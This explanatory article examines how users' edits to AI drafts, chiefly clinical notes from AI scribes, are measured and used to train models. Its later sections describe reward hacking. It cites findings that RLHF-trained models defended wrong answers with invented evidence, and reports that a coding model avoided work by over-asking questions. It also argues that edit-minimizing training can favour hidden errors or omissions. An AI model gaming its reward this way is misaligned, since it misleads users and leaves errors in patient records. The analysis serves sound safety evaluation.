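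The shift toward uncertainty is weaker than it first appears. The rewritten passages also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.5. Based on those averages, hedging terms rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The list contained 386 terms for uncertainty and 46 for certainty, so added text was more likely to make a section look uncertain. The list also included common words such as "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt.

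Even a real shift would not prove that the drafts were overconfident. A clinician who changes "is due to" to "is likely due to" adds one word, whether they are correcting a claim that goes beyond the evidence or just using a customary phrase.

### Why clinicians edit

Researchers can learn the reasons for edits only by asking clinicians. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 UC Irvine clinicians who used the scribe in their outpatient work. They grouped the answers into four reasons, and most clinicians gave more than one.

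| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Making the note professional and easy to review | 26 of 30 |
| Adding the precision and detail their specialty needs | 25 of 30 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 of 30 |
| Correcting inaccuracies | 17 of 30 |

Fewer clinicians mentioned accuracy than any other reason, but some of the errors were alarming. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. In another, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the conversation ended up in the note. These errors could be dangerous if they stayed in the record, but a clinician who was present would probably recognize them at once, while misheard names of rare drugs may be harder to spot.

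Some edits, such as those made for billing, have little to do with how well a draft describes the visit. An oncologist explained that a conversation about consent does not naturally include all the details a bill requires, so the clinician has to add them to the note. A neurosurgeon has to document a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before an insurer will approve an operation. A draft that leaves this out may be a good medical summary, but it is still misaligned with what the surgeon needs, and the patient could be harmed if the insurer refused to pay.

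Concern about legal liability affects how clinicians word diagnoses. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, in case the diagnosis later proved wrong. Such wording can also be good medical practice, since early test results often leave room for doubt. The final text does not show whether a clinician made the edit for legal or medical reasons.

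The table shows how many people gave each reason, not how many edits each reason caused. Guo and colleagues showed the clinicians example edits based on themes from their earlier study, which may have prompted some answers. Most participants were heavy users of the scribe, and people who had stopped using it might have complained more about errors.

Local knowledge is another common reason for editing. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch, by editing AI drafts or by telling the AI what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to the hospital's practices and its patients' expectations. Many of these edits were probably ungrounded, because the model had no way to know such details.

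The experiment also shows that less work for clinicians doesn't always mean a better result. Giving the AI instructions took less effort than editing the draft directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of automation bias.

Some clinicians reduce their editing by doing more work during the visit. Several of those Guo and colleagues interviewed had begun to say details aloud for the AI scribe to record, such as which arm had a rash when the patient only pointed to it. Others summarized the whole visit at the end. These habits give the scribe better information and should shorten later edits, but an edit count would not include the time spent on extra talking or the confusion that technical terms may cause patients.

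## Training models to reduce the edits users make

If editing effort measures misalignment, training a model to reduce it should improve drafts in every way that matters to the user, including accuracy. Most experiments on this kind of training checked only whether the amount of editing fell. One that also checked the drafts against the evidence found that they did not stay true to it.

### Inferring a preference from each edit

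Gao and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged, because retraining it for every user would be expensive and could undo the effects of safety testing. Their method, CIPHER, changes only the instructions the model receives. Each round works as follows:

1. The user supplies a context, such as an article to summarize or notes for an email.
2. CIPHER finds the most similar earlier contexts and combines the preferences it stored for them into one short description.
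3. The model writes a draft that follows this description.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. The edit distance between the two versions is the cost of the round.
6. If the cost is above a threshold, the model compares the two versions and describes the preference that best explains the changes. CIPHER stores this description for later rounds.

The experiments had 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails. Each type of source document had its own hidden style preference. Summaries of news articles had to be playful stories for young children, for example, while summaries of research abstracts had to read like tweets with emojis. CIPHER received no label for the document type.

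The table shows the average number of edits per draft, calculated from the totals that Gao and colleagues report.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One preference, learned from the first five rounds | 326 | 123 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| True preference supplied | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. Applying a single preference to every kind of document made the summaries worse than learning no preferences did.

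Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits, and that drafts written with access to this preference would need the fewest possible edits. They mention that real users also edit to correct mistakes, but their simulated user did not. This was GPT-4, which was told to judge and revise drafts to fit a given style, without seeing the original article or notes. CIPHER then used a prompt about what the changes revealed about the user's "writing style and formatting", so it would have looked for a stylistic reason even if an edit had corrected a fact.

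The experiment shows that a system can learn a user's taste when the user edits only for taste. The simulated user was not looking for false statements, so the results can't show what happens to errors that users overlook.

The simulated user could even make a draft less accurate. In one example, a summary of a jewel robbery reported that the owner's elderly father had been injured. GPT-4 rewrote it as a children's story in which the thieves "accidentally hurt" him, although the summary did not describe the injury as an accident. The edit cost would be lower if the next draft contained the same invented detail.

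Versions that needed less editing did not reliably infer the user's preferences more accurately. Gao and colleagues tested four versions of CIPHER and checked how often the inferred preference was closer to the user's true preference for that type of document than to the preferences for other types. In both tasks, the version that did best on this check needed the most editing. The check is crude and the results varied between runs, so this may be due to chance.

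Three people also edited 20 summaries, some written by CIPHER and some by a model that had the true preference. Each person made an average of 211 edits across CIPHER's summaries and 98 across the others. If each method supplied ten summaries, that is about 21 edits per CIPHER summary, compared with 165 when GPT-4 simulated the user. Simulated users may therefore edit far more than people do. The three people were also following a prescribed style, so their edits are weak evidence of how they would have handled factual errors.

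### Edits as examples, preferences and costs

Misra and colleagues retrain the model itself, and point out that a log of edits can provide three kinds of training data. The model can learn to imitate the edited versions. It can also learn from preferences, with each edited version preferred to the original draft. Finally, a second model can learn to predict how much users will edit a draft, and reinforcement learning can then train the assistant to write drafts that are predicted to need little editing.

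Only the last of these methods uses the size of an edit in training. When edits serve as preferences, restoring a missing "not" and rewriting a whole paragraph each count as one win for the edited version.

The theory gives a different guarantee for each method. For imitation, it depends on how far one round of editing takes a draft toward the ideal. Suppose users have at least a chance γ of turning any draft into the best response. Misra and colleagues prove that

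distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

where distance compares the mix of responses with the ideal assistant's, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If γ is 0.1 and the distance before editing is 0.8, the distance afterwards could still be 0.72. More examples would not help, because the model would be imitating edited versions that are themselves far from ideal.

Training on preferences avoids this limit, since the edited version only has to be better than the draft. Under the balance equation, and with β set to 1, the probability that a pair favours y′ over y is

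1 / (1 + exp(c(x, y′) − c(x, y)))

where c is the expected edit cost. If the costs are equal, either version is as likely to win. If y′ would need three fewer edits, it wins 95 percent of the time. With enough data, this method can get as close to the ideal assistant as desired, provided that the model is capable of representing the ideal assistant and the data cover the responses it has to compare.

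The guarantee for reinforcement learning requires a cost that is simple enough to learn and an original model that produces good responses often enough. It does not require the balance equation. But all three guarantees define a good response by its expected edit cost, so none of them covers errors that users overlook.

Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 simulated edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails. The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and a larger model simulated the user. Some training data came from a "strong user", who edited to satisfy every preference, and some from a "weak user", who edited to satisfy only a sample of them. All the tests used the strong user. The table shows edits as a percentage of the draft's length.

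| Training method | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 94 | 51 | 49 |
| Imitation | 54 | 93 | 42 | 45 |
| Preferences | 108 | 83 | 34 | 34 |
| Both in one model | 21 | 36 | 34 | 49 |
| Choosing between trained models | 28 | 44 | 42 | 37 |

Imitation worked much better on summaries when the training edits satisfied every preference, as the theory predicts. Training on preferences did best or tied for best on emails, but on summaries with strong-user data it produced drafts that needed more edits than the untrained model's. The models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off the repeated text before scoring.

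The last row describes a system that tries several trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts receive the fewest edits. It was not the best method in any column, but its largest gap from the best method was smaller than any other method's. The results were similar when a different model simulated the user.

Misra and colleagues show that training can reduce edits by a simulated user with fixed tastes. They did not measure whether the drafts were accurate, so it remains unclear whether training also reduces serious errors. They did not test reinforcement learning on edit cost, because the version in their theory is hard to implement, and they leave a study with human users to future work.

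### Edits based on facts the model never had

Jeong and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They compared AI drafts from 30,000 clinical visits between 2023 and 2026, in more than 50 specialties, with the clinicians' edited versions. They focused on the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and treatment plan. Their classification makes three distinctions.

| Distinction | Example of one kind | Example of the other |
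|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis found in the patient's earlier notes | Adding a test result the model never received |
| General or personal | Correcting a wrong dose | Spelling out abbreviations because one clinician dislikes them |

An edit can be correct even when nothing in the model's input supports it, since the clinician may have spoken to the patient or a colleague. But if such an edit adds a test result, a model trained on the final note may learn to make up plausible results.

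The estimate that more than 45 percent of notes contain an ungrounded edit is less precise than it sounds. An LLM flagged 57 percent of the notes, and one of the researchers confirmed 80 percent of a sample of 20, which gives 45.6 percent. With such a small sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out ungrounded edits that the LLM missed.

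Jeong and colleagues trained on a partly synthetic dataset instead of these private notes. They built it from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a public collection of patient records. Three small models summarized each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match the content and style of the clinician's summary. The researchers then trained each small model to imitate the edited summaries, either as they were or after another step had reversed the ungrounded edits.

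The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B. Overlap measures how well the medical terms in the model's summary match those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had removed unsupported statements from the clinicians' summaries used in this comparison, so a model gained nothing by guessing them. An automatic judge scored accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Overlap with clinician | Statements supported by the records | Accuracy score |
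|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Half of ungrounded edits reversed | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| All ungrounded edits reversed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training Qwen on all the edits brought its summaries closer to what clinicians write but made them much less reliable. The other two models also made more unsupported statements after this training. Reversing the ungrounded edits kept 93 percent of Qwen's gain in overlap and restored most of the lost accuracy. This is strong evidence that a draft can get closer to the user's version in one respect while getting worse in another.

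The percentages understate how many unsupported statements training added, because it also made the summaries longer. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on all the edits and 220 after training on the filtered ones. If the number of statements grew in proportion to length, the average summary contained about six times as many unsupported statements after training on all the edits as before, and more than twice as many after training on the filtered ones.

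Nurse practitioners confirmed the main result in a small comparison of summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the summary from the model trained on all edits to be less well supported than the untrained model's. When the model was trained without the ungrounded edits, they judged its summary less well supported in only one case. They were told not to break ties by how serious the unsupported statements were, so the comparison does not measure potential harm.

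A stricter filter also reversed personal edits, but the LLM that sorted the edits agreed with experts on whether an edit was general or personal in only 13 of 25 cases. It did better on whether edits were grounded, agreeing with experts in about 78 percent of cases for one of the models. Separating a doctor's taste from a general improvement seems harder than checking a statement against the records.

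The simulated edits may exaggerate the danger of training on real ones. GPT-5.5 expanded Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, mostly because the clinicians' summaries were longer. Clinicians at UC Irvine, however, tended to shorten their scribe's notes, so real edits may add fewer unsupported facts. Some facts may also have looked unsupported only because MIMIC-III lacks the records that would confirm them.

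Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, a company that sells AI documentation software, and Abridge helps fund the sixth author's laboratory. A vendor may prefer to attribute edits to missing information rather than to faults in its product, and outsiders cannot check the private notes. The warning against training on raw edits is less obviously in a vendor's interest, since those edits are an asset vendors already own.

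If clinicians keep adding the same test result, the model probably needs access to that result. Deleting those edits from the training data stops the model from inventing the result, but it also removes the evidence that the model lacked access to it.

### How a model can lower its edit cost

A model can lower its expected edit cost by making fewer errors, which removes terms from the formula's sum; by matching the user's taste, which lowers P; or by making errors that are harder to notice, which lowers dᵢ, the chance that the user notices an error. An edit log shows the same improvement in all three cases.

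Suppose a false statement takes ten edits to repair and 80 percent of users repair it, for an average of 8 edits per user. If the model leaves the statement out, the average falls to 0. If it words the statement so smoothly that only 20 percent of users repair it, the average falls to 2, but the share of users who send the false statement on rises from 20 to 80 percent. When the model lacks the information to get the fact right, the smoother falsehood may be the draft it can find that users edit least. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards fewer edits favours whatever wording users leave alone.

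The incentive to hide errors depends on how the training uses edits. It is most direct in reinforcement learning that penalizes the effort users spend editing. Choosing between trained models by that effort has a similar effect, since a model whose errors go unnoticed will be chosen more often. Training a model to imitate the edited text does not reward hiding errors, but the model learns to copy any error the user missed. In preference training, a missed error appears in both the draft and the edited version, so the pair does not train the model to avoid it.

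The way researchers measure editing effort can create other loopholes. Misra and colleagues divide the number of edits by the length of the draft, so if a model adds 100 words of harmless padding to a 100-word draft and the user leaves them in, ten edits count as 5 percent instead of 10 percent.

### Evidence that training makes errors harder to notice

There is no direct evidence that training on edits has made a model's errors harder to notice. The experiments by Gao, Misra, Jeong and their colleagues could not show whether people would have caught fewer errors after training, because the simulated editors worked from a prescribed style or a clinician's finished summary.

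The closest evidence comes from approval ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people are likely to approve. In one test, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They accepted 41 percent of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65 percent after it, although the training hardly improved the model's accuracy. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

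In a programming experiment, people had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. After the model was trained, the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because the evaluators also tended to rely on simple tests. Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended because they had not instructed the model to mislead anyone.

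In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these findings and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That argument still applies to edits, but the best-known experiment supports it only weakly.

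Approval ratings also differ from edits. The raters in these experiments judged answers to someone else's questions under a time limit, while a user editing an email often knows the facts and has a reason to get them right. But a rater has to rate every answer, and a user can send a draft without reading it.

A direct test would count the errors in the model's drafts before and after training, and count them again once users had edited the drafts. Suppose the untrained model makes 100 errors and users correct 50, while the trained model makes 70 and users correct 20. If each correction takes one edit, users make 60 percent fewer edits after training, but the finished texts contain 50 errors either way.

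Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* gives better evidence that a model can exploit a reward by doing less. It describes how the company trained Composer, a coding model, while customers were using it. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model itself made to their code. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. The questions were sometimes useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking too many. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

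Composer was avoiding work, not disguising errors, and its reward did not depend on how much users rewrote. A writing assistant trained to reduce users' edits could still do something similar by leaving out uncertain content. A user who noticed the gap would have to fill it, which would mean more editing. But omissions are easy to overlook, so a draft that left out a drug warning could receive fewer edits than one that worded the warning clumsily.

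## Measures that weigh edits by meaning or severity

Edit distance treats every changed word alike, so one remedy is to give important edits more weight. For example, a draft might tell a patient "Take with food" when the medicine should be taken on an empty stomach, and a clinician changes it to "Do not take with food". In another patient's draft, the same instruction is correct, but a clinician changes it to "Take with a meal". A weighted measure would count the first edit more heavily because it corrects an error, while the second only changes the wording.

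The first edit prevents possible harm, while the second only changes the wording. Each takes two word edits if we ignore capital letters and full stops. HTER is 40 percent (2/5) for the correction and 50 percent (2/4) for the paraphrase. A measure of severity should score the correction much higher than the paraphrase.

### Moved and pasted text

Levenshtein distance exaggerates the work of moving or pasting a passage, which takes a few keystrokes however long the passage is. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, borrow a solution from file compression, which saves space by replacing repeated text with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Their method splits a text into phrases. Each phrase is the longest stretch that has already occurred, or a single character if that character is new. The distance from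 a draft S to a final text T is

d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

where LZ counts phrases and S | T is the draft, a separator and the final text in a row. Passages that the editor kept, moved or duplicated add few phrases, while new wording adds many. Moving a 200-character paragraph to the top of a text may add only two or three phrases.

The method does not help with the medicine example. Calculated by hand with the text in lower case, "Do not take with food" scores 9, with one point for the separator, seven for single characters and one for "take with food" as a block. The harmless "Take with a meal" scores 8, and the equally harmless "Take at mealtimes" scores 13.

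Devatine and Abraham tested the distance on Claude 3 Sonnet's answers to 200 accounting questions in French. Four accounting experts each corrected all 200 answers using reference texts that contained the right information. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with editing time, first with the draft alone as S and then with the draft plus the reference text as S.

| Measure | Draft alone | Draft and reference text |
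|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The experts probably pasted passages from the reference texts. When compression distance has those texts to compare against, it counts a pasted passage as only a few phrases. The second column is unfair to the other measures because they count the unused reference text as deletions, so the fair comparison is between compression distance's 0.81 with the reference texts and Levenshtein's 0.68 without them. A company can get this improvement only if it knows which texts its users pasted from.

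Compression distance loses most of its advantage over Levenshtein distance when editors don't paste text. Devatine and Abraham also used the translations from Scarton and colleagues' experiment, where the editing software did not directly support moving blocks of text. For both measures, the correlations with editing time ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across the five translators. Neither test included severity ratings, so at best they show that compression distance measures effort better than Levenshtein distance does.

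### Distances between meanings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Small and colleagues calculated their "semantic change" score in this way, using a model trained on clinical notes. They explain that a note about pneumonia is closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. That is a difference of topic, and a negation leaves the topic as it was.

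*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equal. The average similarity was 0.95 for the negation and 0.89 for the paraphrase. As an illustration, if the medicine example behaved the same way and each edit were scored as one minus the similarity, restoring "do not" would score 0.05 and the "a meal" edit 0.11, so the harmless edit would look about twice as large as the important one.

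The polar bear sentence is a bad case. Cao also took a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of one sentence in each pair. For pairs rated nearly identical in meaning, the paraphrase scored closer to the original than the negation did 77 percent of the time. For looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the negation scored closer in 52 percent of cases. Many real edits are looser still, since users add and cut material as well as rephrasing it.

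Length makes the problem worse, because a small change has little effect on the embedding of a long passage. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a 44-word sentence about research grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" produced a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. A clinical note is several times as long, so negating one sentence in it could lower the similarity even less.

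Researchers can train or adjust embeddings to respond to the differences that matter. Cao gave more weight to the numbers in each embedding that best separated paraphrases from negations, which significantly improved the models' handling of negation. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) trains an embedding for radiology reports to follow a ranking of clinical agreement, since general embeddings are not designed to reflect how serious it is to name the wrong side of the body or give a wrong measurement. The approach is promising, but someone has to decide in advance which differences matter, and an embedding adjusted for negation may still fail to reflect a wrong dose.

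Cao's standard was human ratings of similarity rather than harm. Small and colleagues write that they have begun to establish the clinical relevance of their semantic score.

### Clinical concepts

Another option is to compare the medical facts in the two versions. In a simple scheme, software finds each drug, symptom, test and instruction, treats synonyms as the same concept, and records whether the text affirms or denies each one. The distance is the number of facts added plus the number removed. Changing "Take with food" to "Take with a meal" scores 0 if "food" and "meal" are synonyms. Changing it to "Do not take with food" scores 2, because the edit removes one instruction and adds its opposite.

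This puts the two edits in the right order, but only because the scheme records negation. A scheme that only listed concepts would find "food" in both versions and score both edits 0. *AI in Clinical Practice*, a collection of slides from a 2026 workshop, includes a real example from Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Yazdany and a patient had decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". The correction changes neither the drug nor the diagnosis, so to detect it, the software would have to record what the patient should do with the drug.

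A language model can miss a reversed finding when it compares whole reports. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on pairs of reports that differed by a single negation. The model still tended to rate their similarity at 8 or more out of 10 for a change such as "back muscle spasm" to "no back muscle spasm". The researchers therefore developed a comparison based on medical entities.

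*A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez et al., 2026) applies clinical distances to edits of AI-drafted notes. Jeong and colleagues say it uses lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances as coarse indicators that clinically meaningful edits are present, without characterizing what the edits changed. A hospital could use such indicators to notice when editing has shifted, then read a sample of notes to find out why.

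Counting facts still gives a trivial fact the same weight as a vital one. For example, adding that a patient has no rash counts the same as adding that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Overlap in medical terms can also improve while a text becomes less reliable, as it did when Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered edits.

### Labels for purpose and severity

A language model or a person can judge each edit. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang et al., 2026) uses a language model to weigh edits by how much thought they demand. Changing an experiment's temperature from 273 K to 298 K takes two or three keystrokes, but the writer may have to check laboratory records first, so the measure gives this edit a high weight. On logs of people revising AI suggestions, the measure correlated with editing time at 0.69, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for compression distance.

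That is a real improvement in measuring effort, but effort is only the first step of the claim. A temperature can be hard to check and make no difference to the conclusion. To measure severity, the weights have to reflect harm:

severity-weighted cost = Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the severity weight of the error that edit i corrected, or 0 if it corrected none. With the default MQM weights, an annotator who considered the wrong food instruction critical would score the correction 25 and the paraphrase 0. This is the only one of these measures that gets both the order and the size of the difference right.

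It also needs the most knowledge. For a medicine that patients should take with food, changing "Take with food" to "Do not take with food" would introduce an error. An annotator who has only the two versions can't tell whether the edit fixed an error or introduced one. They need the name of the medicine and a source that says how to take it.

Jeong and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how reliable such labels are. GPT-5.5 divided each set of changes into single-purpose edits and labelled them. The table compares its labels with the experts' and shows how often the experts were unanimous. The grounding results come only from summaries by Gemma, one of the three models.

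| Distinction | GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts | Experts were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 18 of 24 edits | 21 of 25 edits |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 117 of 150 edits | 149 of 236 statements |
| General or personal | 13 of 25 edits | 16 of 25 edits |

Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases that experts also find debatable. Expert labelling is also slow. Three nurse practitioners each labelled all 25 edits, and the 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. At that rate, people could label only a small sample of a hospital's edits.

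None of these labels records severity, and neither do the 11 codes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. Seven PhD students and one MD-PhD student did the coding. They could identify a medication edit but might need a specialist's help to judge its importance. According to Yazdany's slides, the UCSF team is building language models to tag critical safety events in connection with physicians' feedback on AI scribes.

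To validate severity labels, researchers would need one group to label the edits and another to rate the errors in the same drafts without knowing what the editors had changed. Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate how much harm errors in the drafts could do, but could not link those ratings to the edits.

### Errors that nobody changed

If the clinician overlooks the mistake and sends "Take with food", the embedding distance, the concept distance and the severity-weighted cost are all 0. The compression distance is 2, its minimum for this text. No weighting of edits can reveal the mistake, because the clinician made no edits.

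Severity weights can widen the gap in scores between careful and careless editors. A dangerous draft scores 25 if a careful clinician corrects it but 0 if a careless one leaves it uncorrected. A hospital that compared two scribes by severity-weighted edits could therefore prefer the one whose users were less careful.

Finding the errors that users left uncorrected requires checking the finished texts. A hospital could draw a random sample from all its finished notes, including those that nobody edited, and have reviewers who had not edited the notes compare each one with a recording of the visit. The reviewers would mark every error and rate its severity. If serious errors are rare, the sample has to be fairly large. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians found serious errors in 19 of 356 drafts, and with a sample that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.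 Those physicians also used the scribe themselves, and they rated drafts rather than finished notes.

*DeepScore* (2024), which describes how the scribe company DeepScribe assesses its notes, reports the share of notes that clinicians edited only minimally. It separately reports the shares free of major and critical defects. If clinicians begin to edit less while critical defects become more common, the first share will rise while the share free of critical defects falls, a change that a combined score could hide.

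### Correcting for the detection rate

Planted errors offer a way to estimate how many natural errors editors miss. If D is the share of planted errors that editors correct, and C is the number of natural errors they correct, the estimated number of natural errors in the drafts is

N = C / D

and N − C of them remain after editing. D covers both noticing an error and deciding to repair it.

Suppose editors correct 110 serious natural errors in 1,000 drafts. They also correct 88 of 200 serious errors that researchers planted, so the detection rate D is 0.44, the same as for Sarti and colleagues' translators without highlights. The drafts then originally contained about 110 / 0.44 = 250 serious natural errors, of which about 140 remain. With 200 planted errors, sampling error alone means the true detection rate could be between about 37 and 51 percent, which would leave roughly 105 to 185 serious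 natural errors.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as noticeable as natural ones. If the editors caught only 22 percent of the natural errors, the drafts contained 500, of which 390 remain. If they caught 80 percent, the drafts contained about 138, of which 28 remain. Researchers may plant errors that are too obvious, or deliberately choose subtle ones to test the editors. Editors may also read more carefully if they know about the planted errors.

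Annotators can test the assumption by independently checking a random sample of the finished texts. If 140 errors remain in 1,000 texts, they should find about 28 in a sample of 200. If they find 56, about 280 errors probably remain in all the texts, and the editors caught 110 of 390, or 28 percent. In that case, the planted errors were easier to notice than the natural ones. Annotators miss errors too, so even 280 may be too low.

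A single detection rate is also misleading when some kinds of error are much easier to find than others. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, it ranged from 0 to 100 percent for individual planted errors. Researchers can instead estimate a rate Dₖ for each kind of error k and add up the results with severity weights:

total severity = Σ wₖ Cₖ / Dₖ

Dividing the number of corrected errors by the detection rate works badly for errors that editors almost never catch. The six translators without highlights had 24 chances to correct a wrong acronym and did so once. At that rate, every corrected acronym would count as 24 errors, and a second catch would have halved the estimate. If nobody had caught any, the formula would have given no estimate. Counting such errors requires checking the finished texts directly.

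Planting errors in real medical notes is dangerous because the editor may leave them in. The software would have to remove every planted error before the note reached the patient's record. A simulation avoids this risk, but people may work differently when no patient is involved.

### Records of reading time

Reading time helps distinguish a draft that someone checked from one that nobody read. *For the record* reports that few studies of AI scribes measure the work of editing, and cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At the workshop where Yazdany spoke, Lee, an emergency physician, gave the example of a physician who signs a note in five seconds between patients. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 20 words in that time, so the lack of edits would be almost no evidence about the rest of the note.

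Researchers can combine reading times with planted errors to estimate how many errors editors miss. Suppose editors catch 10 percent of planted errors when they have a draft open for less than ten seconds and 60 percent when they take longer. They correct 10 natural errors in the drafts they rushed and 60 in an equal number of drafts they spent longer on. If researchers counted only these corrections, the rushed drafts would seem to have one-sixth as many errors. Dividing each count by its catch rate gives an estimated 100 natural errors in both groups, of which 90 remain in the rushed drafts and 40 in the others.

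These figures are invented, and real records would be less tidy. A draft can stay open while the clinician talks to a patient, so a long time doesn't prove that anybody read the whole draft. An experienced editor may need less time to find the same error, but a very short time is still good evidence that nobody read it all.
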